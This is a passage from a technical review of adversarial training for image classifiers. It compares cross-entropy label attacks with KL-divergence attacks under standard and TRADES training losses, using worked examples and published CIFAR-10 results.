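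Most of the divergence at s comes from the dog class, whose probability falls from 0.45 to 0.20. That fall adds 0.365 to the sum, and the other two classes subtract 0.128. Dog is the only serious rival to cat in this picture, so lowering its probability changes the distribution a lot while making the "cat" prediction safer. Such a change never increases the label attack's loss, which depends only on the probability of "cat".

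### Wrong answers and changed answers

The two attacks correspond to different definitions of an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what they compare the classifier's answer on the perturbed input with:

- Prediction change: the answer differs from the classifier's answer on the original input.
- Corrupted instance: the answer differs from the true label of the original input.
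- Error region: the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed input.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually cannot measure the error-region version, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. When an image perturbation is too small for a person to notice, the true label stays the same, so the error-region version agrees with the corrupted-instance version.

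The label attack looks for a corrupted instance, where the model's answer is wrong, while the divergence attack looks for a prediction change. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that under the prediction-change definition, the original answer may be wrong and the new one right, as happens at u. The divergence attack is also looser than this definition because it measures change in the probabilities, so it can choose s, where the answer does not change. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly describes the TRADES attack as finding the greatest difference from the natural prediction instead of the most adversarial data.

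Diochnos and colleagues show that the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide if the classifier is right on every original input and small perturbations never change the true label, but not in general. For a simple family of classifiers that output "yes" only when every bit in a chosen set is 1, the definitions sometimes led to significantly different bounds on robustness.

The difference also appears in the two-class bound behind TRADES. Robust error counts examples that the model misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, while the bound's robustness term limits only the risk that a perturbation changes the prediction. Searching for changed predictions is reasonable in this bound because the accuracy term covers errors on clean images. Without that term, the bound doesn't justify using the search to find errors.

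### Do misclassified training images matter?

A test image that the network already misclassifies counts against robust accuracy whatever the attack does to it. In training, the choice of perturbation for such an image can still affect the weights. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) tracks this by sorting training images into five groups. Two are for images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and three are for images that it misclassifies, because an attack on a misclassified image can leave the prediction unchanged, change it to another wrong class, or correct it.

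In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) argue that the label attack is poorly suited to misclassified images. Consider a linear classifier that answers +1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and a point at (0.3, 0.4) whose true label is +1. The score, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is −0.3, so the classifier is wrong. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.1, the label attack moves the point to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is −0.5, further from the boundary. An attack on the predicted label moves it to (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1. They prove that, for linear models with logistic loss, attacking the predicted label of a misclassified input never leaves it further from the boundary than attacking the true label.

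They conclude that the label attack produces needlessly hard examples, and that a large network overfits by bending its decision boundary around them, which is the only way it can fit them. They also criticise TRADES because its KL term reinforces correct and incorrect predictions equally. Their method attacks the predicted label and then trains on the true one.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how important these images are. They call adversarial examples made from misclassified inputs "undefined", since the usual definition requires the model to classify the original input correctly. They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a PGD-10 label attack. One group consisted of the 13% of training images that this network misclassified, and the other was an equally large group of correctly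 classified images. They then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time, and measured robust accuracy on the test set with PGD-20.

| Change made to one group | Misclassified group | Correctly classified group |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy fell drastically | Fell slightly |
| One-step attack in place of PGD-10 | Hardly changed | Tended to fall |
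| KL term added to the training loss | Rose significantly | Rose less |

Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed did the most damage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that label attacks on them are mainly harmful. But the two papers address different outcomes. Altinisik and colleagues aim to improve accuracy on ordinary test data and report robustness comparable to that of existing methods.

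Based on the one-step result, Wang and colleagues suggested that the choice of attack on misclassified images may have negligible influence, provided the attack is moderately good. But their one-step attack still maximises cross-entropy to the true label. It searches less thoroughly for the same kind of perturbation, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attack pushes a misclassified image towards the right answer, as the divergence attack can.

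A later experiment in the same paper comes closer. From these results, Wang and colleagues built a method called MART, which uses the label attack on every image and changes the training loss:

$$-\log q_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} q_k\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\,(1 - p_y)$$

The first two terms fall as the probability of the correct class rises and that of its strongest rival drops. The factor 1 − p_y gives the KL term more weight when the network does badly on the clean image. It is 0.10 for the confident cat picture and 0.70 for the misclassified one. When Wang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with KL divergence in MART's attack, they saw no benefit. They kept the training loss fixed, so the experiment does compare the attack losses, but they used a single network and dataset and evaluated the results only with PGD-20.

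That last limitation matters for MART. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, Wang and colleagues measured PGD-20 robust accuracy at the end of training as 57.39% for MART, 53.16% for TRADES and 49.31% for standard adversarial training. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) later compared the methods on the same architecture. MART again led TRADES under PGD-20, by 58.10% to 56.30%, but its 51.11% under AutoAttack was below both TRADES (53.07%) and standard adversarial training (51.92%). Much of the gain that Wang and colleagues attributed to handling misclassified images therefore seems to depend on which attack is used for evaluation.

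### Inverse adversaries

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, object to using the natural prediction as a reference when it is wrong. They ranked test images by how well a network classified them without an attack, then split the ranking in half. As the attack grew stronger, an adversarially trained network lost accuracy more steeply on the worse-classified half. They infer that matching the perturbed prediction to the natural one may be useless or harmful when both are wrong. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because images that a network classifies with little confidence tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so we would expect attacks to succeed on them more often whatever the training method.

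Their remedy is the inverse adversarial example, an image with a small perturbation that lowers cross-entropy to the true label. They still make adversarial examples with the label attack, but the KL term compares the prediction on the adversarial example with the prediction on the inverse example. To save time, they use one inverse perturbation for all images of a class, update it one step at a time during training, and limit it to 4/255.

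By this definition, the perturbation that leads to u in the misclassified cat example is an inverse adversary, since it lowers cross-entropy from 1.204 to 0.511. The divergence attack produces it only incidentally, because its objective doesn't use the true label. Dong and colleagues would use u as the target prediction, whereas TRADES treats the perturbed input as the adversarial example and pulls its prediction back towards the natural one.

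With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 49.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 59.55% and 25.73% against 54.36% and 23.14%. The basic version, with a separate inverse example for each image and without the later additions, scored 83.97% and 48.33% on CIFAR-10, so replacing the natural prediction came with higher clean accuracy but slightly lower robustness than TRADES. The robustness gain appeared only after Dong and colleagues added a term that keeps the inverse example's internal features close to the clean image's and away from the adversarial one's, and averaged the reference prediction over epochs. Their method also differs from TRADES in its attack and in the rest of its training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong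 natural predictions.

### Cross-entropy can rise without an error

The label attack is meant to cause wrong answers, but its loss is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is wrong. With K classes, the network must be wrong if the correct class has a probability below 1/K, because some other class then has a higher one. It must be right if that probability is above 1/2. In between, whether it is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which doesn't affect the cross-entropy. With two classes, there is no gap between these thresholds. With ten, the gap covers cross-entropies from 0.69 to 2.30, and with 200, it covers 0.69 to 5.30.

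The ten-class construction described earlier, in which the attack selects an evenly spread but correct prediction over a wrong one, lies in this gap. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give the general form of this construction and a small classifier for which they work out the best perturbation exactly. The input has two coordinates, and the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.8.

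Cross-entropy is highest for the perturbation (0, 0.8), which changes the logits to 0.2, 0 and 0. The network is less confident but still right. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) changes the logits to about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the network wrongly answers "class 3". Cross-entropy is 0.97 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second, so even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would return the perturbation that fails to change the answer.

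The divergence attack would do better here. On the same classifier, the KL divergence from the natural prediction is highest near the perturbation (0.75, 0.28) or its mirror image (−0.75, 0.28). At the first of these, the logits are about 0.72, −0.75 and 0.75, so the classifier narrowly predicts class 3. Raising one wrong class and lowering the other changes the distribution more than raising both equally, and here it also produces an error. In the uncertain cat example, maximizing the change did not produce an error, so neither loss is always better at finding errors.

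Robey and colleagues propose to maximise the margin instead, which is the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. For each wrong class j, the attack runs a separate search for

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin over all classes. They prove that if this largest margin is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation does. The guarantee assumes that each search finds its true maximum, which gradient methods cannot promise for a deep network. The training loss remains cross-entropy. It is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, which makes it suitable for the defender to minimise, but raising an upper bound need not raise the error itself.

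On nine published CIFAR-10 networks, this attack, called BETA, gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster on average. It needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and more on datasets with more classes. Gowal and colleagues found, however, that using a margin as the attack loss in training caused noticeable gradient masking. The margin also still targets the true label, so on a misclassified image it pushes the network further into its mistake and does not answer the objection of Altinisik and colleagues.

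### Attack success on trained networks

Fakorede and colleagues compared attack losses by running PGD-20 against the same two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one from standard adversarial training and one from TRADES. Besides cross-entropy and KL divergence, they tried minimising a measure of their own, which is small when the probabilities of the wrong classes are close to that of the correct class.

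| Attack loss | Accuracy, standard adversarial training | Accuracy, TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.10% | 82.65% |
| Cross-entropy to the label | 52.78% | 52.82% |
| Spread around the correct class | 53.95% | 54.32% |
| KL from the natural prediction | 68.03% | 68.87% |

Cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about 30 points and KL divergence by about 15. The KL attack was weak even against the TRADES network, which had trained on such attacks. The spread measure also uses the true label, though its formula is quite different from that of cross-entropy, and it lowered accuracy almost as much. This suggests the choice of target matters more than the formula.

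Two effects could explain the KL result. The divergence attack may fail to change correct predictions, as in the uncertain cat example, and it may turn wrong predictions into correct ones, as in the misclassified example. If the accuracy counts every final prediction, both effects raise it, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. Either way, the result is about the attack as a test of robustness. Someone who measured robustness only with TPGD, the *Torchattacks* library's version of the TRADES attack, would get a figure that is much too high. Finding out whether weaker attacks of this kind make worse training examples would require comparing networks trained on each attack.

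Cross-entropy is not the strongest label-based loss either. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), combined it with AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss (DLR), which compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. Their simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy for the gradient the attack computes before its main loop and DLR for all later steps. An extended version adds a few early steps that push the prediction away from an unlikely class. They compared both versions with a targeted attack that tries several wrong classes in turn.

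| Robust accuracy under each attack (WideResNet-28-10) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| Extended hybrid | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Targeted attack | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

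The extended hybrid came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack and 272 for cross-entropy alone. A label attack can therefore avoid most of the weakness of cross-entropy with almost no extra computing time, without changing its target to the natural prediction.

The size of that weakness also fits the argument about the number of classes. Cross-entropy was weaker than the targeted attack by 3.0 points with ten classes, 5.3 with 100 and 6.2 with TinyImageNet's 200. But the gap was 4.3 points on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits that also has ten classes, so the number of classes is unlikely to be the only cause.

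## Accuracy when only the attack loss is changed

To isolate the effect of the attack loss, researchers need to train two networks with different attack losses but the same training loss, data and settings, then test both with the same strong attack. Comparing TRADES with standard adversarial training doesn't do this, because their training losses also differ.

### The headline result in the TRADES paper

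Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training. Both methods used a WideResNet-34-10 and were tested with PGD-20. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 only to 56.43%, so the result does not depend on stopping the test attack early. With β = 1, TRADES beat standard adversarial training on both measures, with 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy.

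These figures compare two complete training methods, and the baseline may also come from a different training pipeline. Its clean accuracy equals the figure Mądry and colleagues published, whereas Zhang and colleagues' own implementation of standard adversarial training, which they used for other tests, reached 85.49%.

The gap is much smaller when one team trains both networks and tests them with AutoAttack. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, a ResNet-18 trained with standard adversarial training averaged 83.59% clean accuracy and 45.83% robust accuracy over three runs. TRADES with β = 3 averaged 83.62% and 46.92%. At nearly equal clean accuracy, TRADES led by 1.1 points rather than 9.6. It led by 1.2 points in the AutoAttack results of Fakorede and colleagues, who used the same architecture as the headline comparison.

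Even this smaller gap mixes the effects of two losses. The difference between the training losses is easiest to see with two classes and β = 1. Let a be the probability of the correct class on the clean image and b its probability on the perturbed image. Subtracting the TRADES loss from the standard loss leaves

$$(1-a)\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right]$$

At β = 1, the standard loss is higher than the TRADES loss whenever the perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class. If that probability falls from a = 0.9 to b = 0.6, the standard loss is 0.511 and the TRADES loss is 0.332. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* proves the inequality and concludes that TRADES is easier to optimise, which allows a larger β. A lower loss value is weak support for that conclusion, because halving any loss also lowers it without making the problem easier. At β = 6, the TRADES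 loss in this example is 1.463, most of it from the divergence term.

An experiment with random labels gives stronger evidence that the training loss matters by itself. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on them. TRADES learned nearly all the random labels, on perturbed images as well as clean ones. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, and larger networks, other optimisers and a one-step attack did not help. They then kept the label attack and changed the training loss to

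$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[-\log p_y\big] + \gamma\,\big[-\log q_y\big]$$

where p is the prediction on the clean image and q the prediction on the perturbed one. They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so the network could fit the clean images before the perturbed ones, and training converged. On true labels both recipes fit the training set almost perfectly, so the failure is specific to an extreme case. But it shows that adding a clean-image term, as TRADES does, can change the outcome of training even if the attack stays the same.

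### Four combinations of attack and training loss

Gowal and colleagues removed the confound in 2020 by training models with all four combinations of the two attack losses and the two training losses. They used a WideResNet-28-10 (36 million weights) and generated training examples with PGD-10, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.

The comparison was run twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone for 200 epochs and once with 500,000 extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The extra images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so a separate classifier trained on clean images labeled them. In the second run, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra images.

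Adversarially trained networks can lose robustness late in training, so Gowal and colleagues tested each network throughout training with PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images and kept the weights from its most robust point. They trained two networks per setting and kept the one that did better on the held-out images. The final test, on the full test set, combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with five restarts each, and a targeted attack with ten. It gave 53.38% for a published network that scores 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard, so it is about as strong as AutoAttack.

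| Training loss | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra images | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Label | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Standard | Divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | Label | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | Divergence | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

Under the standard training loss, switching from the label attack to the divergence attack raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points. With the extra images, the same switch raised clean accuracy by 0.93 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.52 points.

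Under the TRADES training loss, the choice of attack made less difference. The label attack gave 0.85 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.47 points less with the extra images. It gave slightly higher clean accuracy in both cases, by 0.27 and 0.76 points.

In the same four results, the advantage of TRADES comes entirely from its training loss, and its divergence attack reduces that advantage. On CIFAR-10 alone, the robust accuracy of TRADES is 1.11 points above that of standard adversarial training. Starting from the standard recipe, changing the training loss adds 1.96 points, and then changing the attack loss subtracts 0.85. In the opposite order, changing the attack loss subtracts 2.27 points, and then changing the training loss adds 3.38.

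With the extra images, TRADES leads by 1.04 points. Changing the attack loss contributes +0.47 points if the training loss is changed first and −1.52 if it is changed afterward. Which attack is better for robustness therefore depends on the training loss.

### Differences compared with run-to-run variation

Two training runs with identical settings end with slightly different accuracies because the initial weights and the order of the images vary. To measure this variation, Gowal and colleagues ran the standard recipe ten times. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with the extra images. Clean accuracy varied more on CIFAR-10 alone (84.85 ± 1.20%) than with the extra images (± 0.25 points).

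Using the divergence attack with the standard training loss lowers robustness by far more than this spread. The drop is 2.27 points on CIFAR-10 alone, about ten times the spread, and 1.52 points with the extra images, about six times. Clean accuracy rises by nearly three times the spread without the extra images and nearly four times with them.

The TRADES rows are less certain because the study gives no spread for them. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, later trained TRADES three times on the same architecture with an improved recipe and found a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy. If each network in the grid varied by about that much, the difference between two of them would vary by about 0.33 points. The label attack's 0.85-point lead is 2.6 times that, so it is probably real. The divergence attack's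 0.47-point lead with extra images is only about 1.4 times that, so it could easily be due to chance.

The direction of that second difference also depends on the test. Gowal and colleagues also ran a weaker one, PGD-40 with a margin loss, on which training with the extra images gave 61.25% accuracy with the label attack and 61.11% with the divergence attack.

There is also a small bias because the figures for the standard recipe are averages over ten runs, while the other rows report the better of two runs, chosen on the held-out images. The better of two random draws exceeds the average by about 0.56 times the spread, or 0.13 points here. This slightly favours the divergence attack under the standard training loss, so the true drop in robustness may be a little larger than the table shows.

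### Why the effect depends on the training loss

The misclassified cat picture from the previous section suggests an explanation. The divergence attack made the network classify the picture correctly, while the label attack increased the network's confidence in the wrong class.

Standard adversarial training trains the model only on the perturbed image. With the divergence attack, the cross-entropy on this image is 0.511, lower than the 1.204 on the clean image. With the label attack, it is 1.897. The divergence attack therefore produces an easier training example, and training on easier examples would explain both the higher clean accuracy and the lower robust accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues also found weak test results for the divergence attack, which is consistent with this explanation.

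TRADES trains on the clean image under either attack, and its second term penalises any change in the prediction, even one towards the right answer. The perturbation that corrects the cat picture produces a divergence of 0.208, which adds 1.25 to the loss at β = 6, while the label attack's perturbation produces a divergence of 0.074 and adds 0.44. So when the clean prediction is wrong, the label attack puts less pressure on the network to keep its clean and perturbed predictions close. This might explain the label attack's small advantage on CIFAR-10 alone, but the study cannot confirm it because it did not measure how the attacks treated misclassified images.

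The extra images may weaken that advantage because their labels come from a classifier and are sometimes wrong. When a label is wrong, a label attack pushes the prediction away from an incorrect class. To reduce the effect of such errors, Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the given label to other classes. They saw no improvement, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

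### Matched and mixed objectives

In standard adversarial training, the attack raises the same quantity that the weight update lowers. The same is true of TRADES in its original form. Its clean cross-entropy term does not depend on the perturbation, so a perturbation that maximises the divergence also maximises the whole training loss. Using the label attack with the TRADES loss, or the divergence attack with the standard loss, breaks this match. If A is the attack loss and T the training loss, the procedure becomes

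$$\hat\delta(\theta) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} A(\theta,\delta), \qquad \text{then change } \theta \text{ to reduce } T(\theta,\hat\delta)$$

The training loss at this perturbation can be lower than its worst case:

$$T(\theta,\hat\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} T(\theta,\delta)$$

In the cat example, the label attack produces a divergence of 0.074, although 0.208 is reachable, and the divergence attack produces a cross-entropy of 0.511, although 1.897 is reachable. The training loss can therefore fall during mixed training without any reduction in the worst-case loss. The bounds on robust error that justify the two original recipes use the worst-case loss, so they do not apply to mixed training, even if the attack finds the exact maximum of its own loss.

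Mixing the losses also affects the gradient. PGD's result depends on the weights, but training treats the perturbation as a constant. The full derivative of the training loss, where it exists, has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,T(\theta,\hat\delta(\theta)) = \frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat\delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial T}{\partial \delta}$$

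The weight update uses only the first part. When A and T match, the second part is zero at an exact maximum. A pixel value strictly inside its limit has zero gradient at the maximum, because otherwise moving it would raise the loss. A pixel value that the gradient pushes against its limit stays there after a small change in the weights, so it also contributes nothing. This is the intuition behind Danskin's theorem in this setting.

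When the losses differ, the first argument fails. A pixel value inside its limit has zero gradient for the attack loss but may have a nonzero gradient for the training loss, so the update omits part of the derivative. The second argument still holds, and the omitted part comes only from pixel values inside the limit. It may be small if the attack pushes most values to the limit, but a small weight change can also make the maximum jump to a different perturbation.

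Losing this theoretical support did not reliably hurt accuracy. On CIFAR-10 alone, the mixed combination of TRADES with the label attack was the most robust of the four, while the other mixed combination was the least robust. Whether the objectives match is therefore a poor predictor of the result.

Robey and colleagues' argument for a margin-based attack also supports deliberately using different losses for the attack and for training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tested this idea by combining that attack with a cross-entropy training loss. This combination eliminated robust overfitting, the drop in robustness on test images late in training, and outperformed standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART when all the methods used their final weights.

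Matched objectives do not guarantee the right classifier either. Awasthi and colleagues studied H-consistency, where H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. A loss is H-consistent if bringing it close to its minimum within H also brings the robust error close to its minimum within H. They constructed a two-class problem in which one linear classifier has zero robust error, but minimising the TRADES loss does not select it for any positive β. Cross-entropy maximised over perturbations is also not H-consistent in general. Both proofs assume the exact worst-case perturbation, so a stronger attack would not fix the problem.

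### Other ways to trade clean accuracy for robustness

Under the standard training loss, the divergence attack exchanges robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Researchers can make a similar exchange by changing β in TRADES. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on a ResNet-18, using the divergence attack in training and PGD-20 as the test:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
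| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.54 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.79, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 0.97 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.10. The trade-off was much milder on MNIST, probably because the task is easier. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 there increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

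On this scale, the divergence attack looks like a reasonable way to gain clean accuracy. Under the standard loss on CIFAR-10 alone, it loses 0.68 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. Lowering β from 2 to 1 loses about two points for each point gained, and lowering it from 3 to 2 loses about one. But the architectures and tests differ, and the spread of 1.2 points in clean accuracy makes the 0.68 figure imprecise. The grid has only one setting of TRADES per attack, so it doesn't show whether a smaller β would have matched the standard loss with the divergence attack.

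*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* extended the β sweep to larger values and evaluated robustness with AutoAttack. It also ran TRADES with the early-stopping version of the divergence attack, which ends its search soon after the network first misclassifies the image. Each figure is the average of three ResNet-18 runs.

| β | Clean, full attack | AutoAttack, full attack | Clean, early stopping | AutoAttack, early stopping |
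|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.62% | 46.92% | 84.45% | 45.75% |
| 6 | 81.45% | 48.04% | 82.48% | 47.48% |
| 9 | 79.42% | 48.53% | 81.06% | 47.98% |
| 12 | 77.91% | 48.20% | 80.27% | 48.08% |
| 15 | 76.60% | 48.39% | 79.41% | 48.48% |
| 21 | 75.03% | 47.64% | 78.18% | 48.40% |

With the full attack, robust accuracy peaked around β = 9, while clean accuracy kept falling. Raising β from 9 to 21 lowered clean accuracy by 4.39 points and robust accuracy by 0.89 points.

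At β = 3, 6 and 9, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the divergence attack did under the standard training loss. However, changing β while keeping the full attack gives nearly the same results. Early stopping with β = 15 gave 79.41% clean and 48.48% robust accuracy, and the full attack with β = 9 gave 79.42% and 48.53%. The result for early stopping with β = 6 lies almost exactly on a straight line between the full attack's results at β = 3 and β = 6.

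Comparing attacks at a single β can therefore make one method look better when it is only at a different point on the same trade-off curve. This could explain the TRADES results of Gowal and colleagues with extra images, where the label attack had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. It fits their results on CIFAR-10 alone less well, because there the label attack was higher on both.

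Changing the training loss did improve both clean accuracy and robustness in the ResNet-18 experiments. The method, FAIT, keeps the full divergence attack but saves the image from an early PGD step. Its training loss replaces the divergence between the clean and final predictions with the sum of the divergence from the clean prediction to the prediction on the saved image and the divergence from that prediction to the final one. With the image from the second step and β = 12, FAIT reached 80.31% clean accuracy and 49.41% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.42% and 48.53% for the most robust TRADES result.

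The size limit used in training offers another way to make the trade. Gowal and colleagues raised it for standard adversarial training while keeping the test limit at 8/255:

| Recipe and training limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra images | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Standard, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
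| Standard, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, a 20% larger limit brought the standard recipe within 0.10 points of TRADES in robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not fall steadily as the limit grows, but the 1.47-point reversal is not surprising because repeated runs vary by 1.20 points. With the extra images, the larger limit closed only about a third of the gap. Gowal and colleagues also tried larger limits with TRADES and noticed no similar improvement, possibly because β already controls the trade-off.

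A label attack with a slightly larger limit can thus provide most of the robustness that TRADES gains on CIFAR-10 alone, without any change to the training loss or the attack target.

### Which attack loss the leading recipes use

The grid is from 2020, and its accuracies are far below current ones. Gowal and colleagues reached higher accuracy in the same study by combining several changes. Averaging the weights during training added 1.41 points of robust accuracy to the standard recipe without extra images. Replacing the network's activation function with a smoother one, Swish, added 0.80 points, close to the 0.85 points they gained by switching to the label attack under TRADES.

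Their final recipe nevertheless used TRADES in its original form. With weight averaging, Swish and a 267-million-parameter WideResNet-70-16, it reached 57.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with extra images. They did not report the same recipe with a label attack, so it is unknown whether the 0.85-point advantage remains when combined with the other improvements.

Later gains came with much more data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, ranks a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The second-place entry modifies the activations of the same trained network, so it is not an independent test of a training recipe. The top CIFAR-100 network, from 2023, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy and was trained with 50 million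 synthetic images.

The leaderboard has few recent recipes to compare. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit. They were published between 2018 and 2024, so the 2024 recipe was still among the newest.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 network, lists its training settings as the TRADES loss with β = 5, ten PGD steps of 2/255, label smoothing of 0.1 and weight averaging. The original TRADES recipe uses PGD to maximise KL divergence, but the list does not specify the attack loss. These settings alone are therefore consistent with training on either divergence attacks or attacks that maximise cross-entropy to the true label.

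This ambiguity is common because "the TRADES loss" can refer to the training loss alone or to the whole min-max objective. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe cross-entropy as the usual attack loss and discuss the KL term of TRADES under the weight update. *SORA* explicitly puts KL divergence in the attack for its TRADES baseline, but the 2025 benchmark of 1,440 training configurations used a label attack with the TRADES training loss. A leaderboard entry labelled "TRADES" is therefore evidence for the training loss, but it is evidence for the divergence attack only if its code or paper specifies that attack.

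Changing only the attack loss in a current recipe would settle whether the 2020 pattern still holds. Wang and colleagues' 2020 test with MART is too small to settle it, and researchers who swapped the losses while reusing perturbations from earlier epochs were testing a different training procedure. No one appears to have published results for the four combinations on a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. If the effect under TRADES is still about half a point, detecting it would take several compute-intensive training runs for each attack, with β tuned separately so that the comparison does not merely reflect different positions on the trade-off curve.

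## Reusing perturbations across epochs and the case for a fixed target

An ordinary PGD attack starts from scratch each time a training image comes up, and its perturbation is discarded after the weight update. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ATTA, which stores each image's perturbation and resumes the attack from there in the next epoch, or pass through the training set. A strong perturbation can then build up across epochs with only one gradient step in each, which takes a fraction of the computing time of a multi-step attack.

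Reuse also gave them a new reason to prefer the label attack. The label stays the same across epochs, while the natural prediction changes with the weights, so a perturbation made with the divergence attack might go out of date sooner. In their experiment, TRADES with reused perturbations was more robust when trained with the label attack. But other explanations also fit that result, and nobody appears to have run the comparison that would distinguish between them.

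### How ATTA carries a perturbation forward

For each training image, one epoch of ATTA works as follows:

1. Retrieve the perturbation stored in the previous epoch.
2. Shift and mirror the image at random, as training normally does to add variety, and apply the same changes to the perturbation.
3. Take one or a few PGD steps against the current network, starting from the stored perturbation, and project the result back to within ε of the clean image.
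4. Update the weights on the perturbed image.
5. Undo the shift and the mirroring, and store the new perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again. In symbols, with t counting epochs, $\theta_t$ for the weights when the image comes up in epoch t, and one step per epoch:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} A(\delta_t;\theta_t))\big)$$

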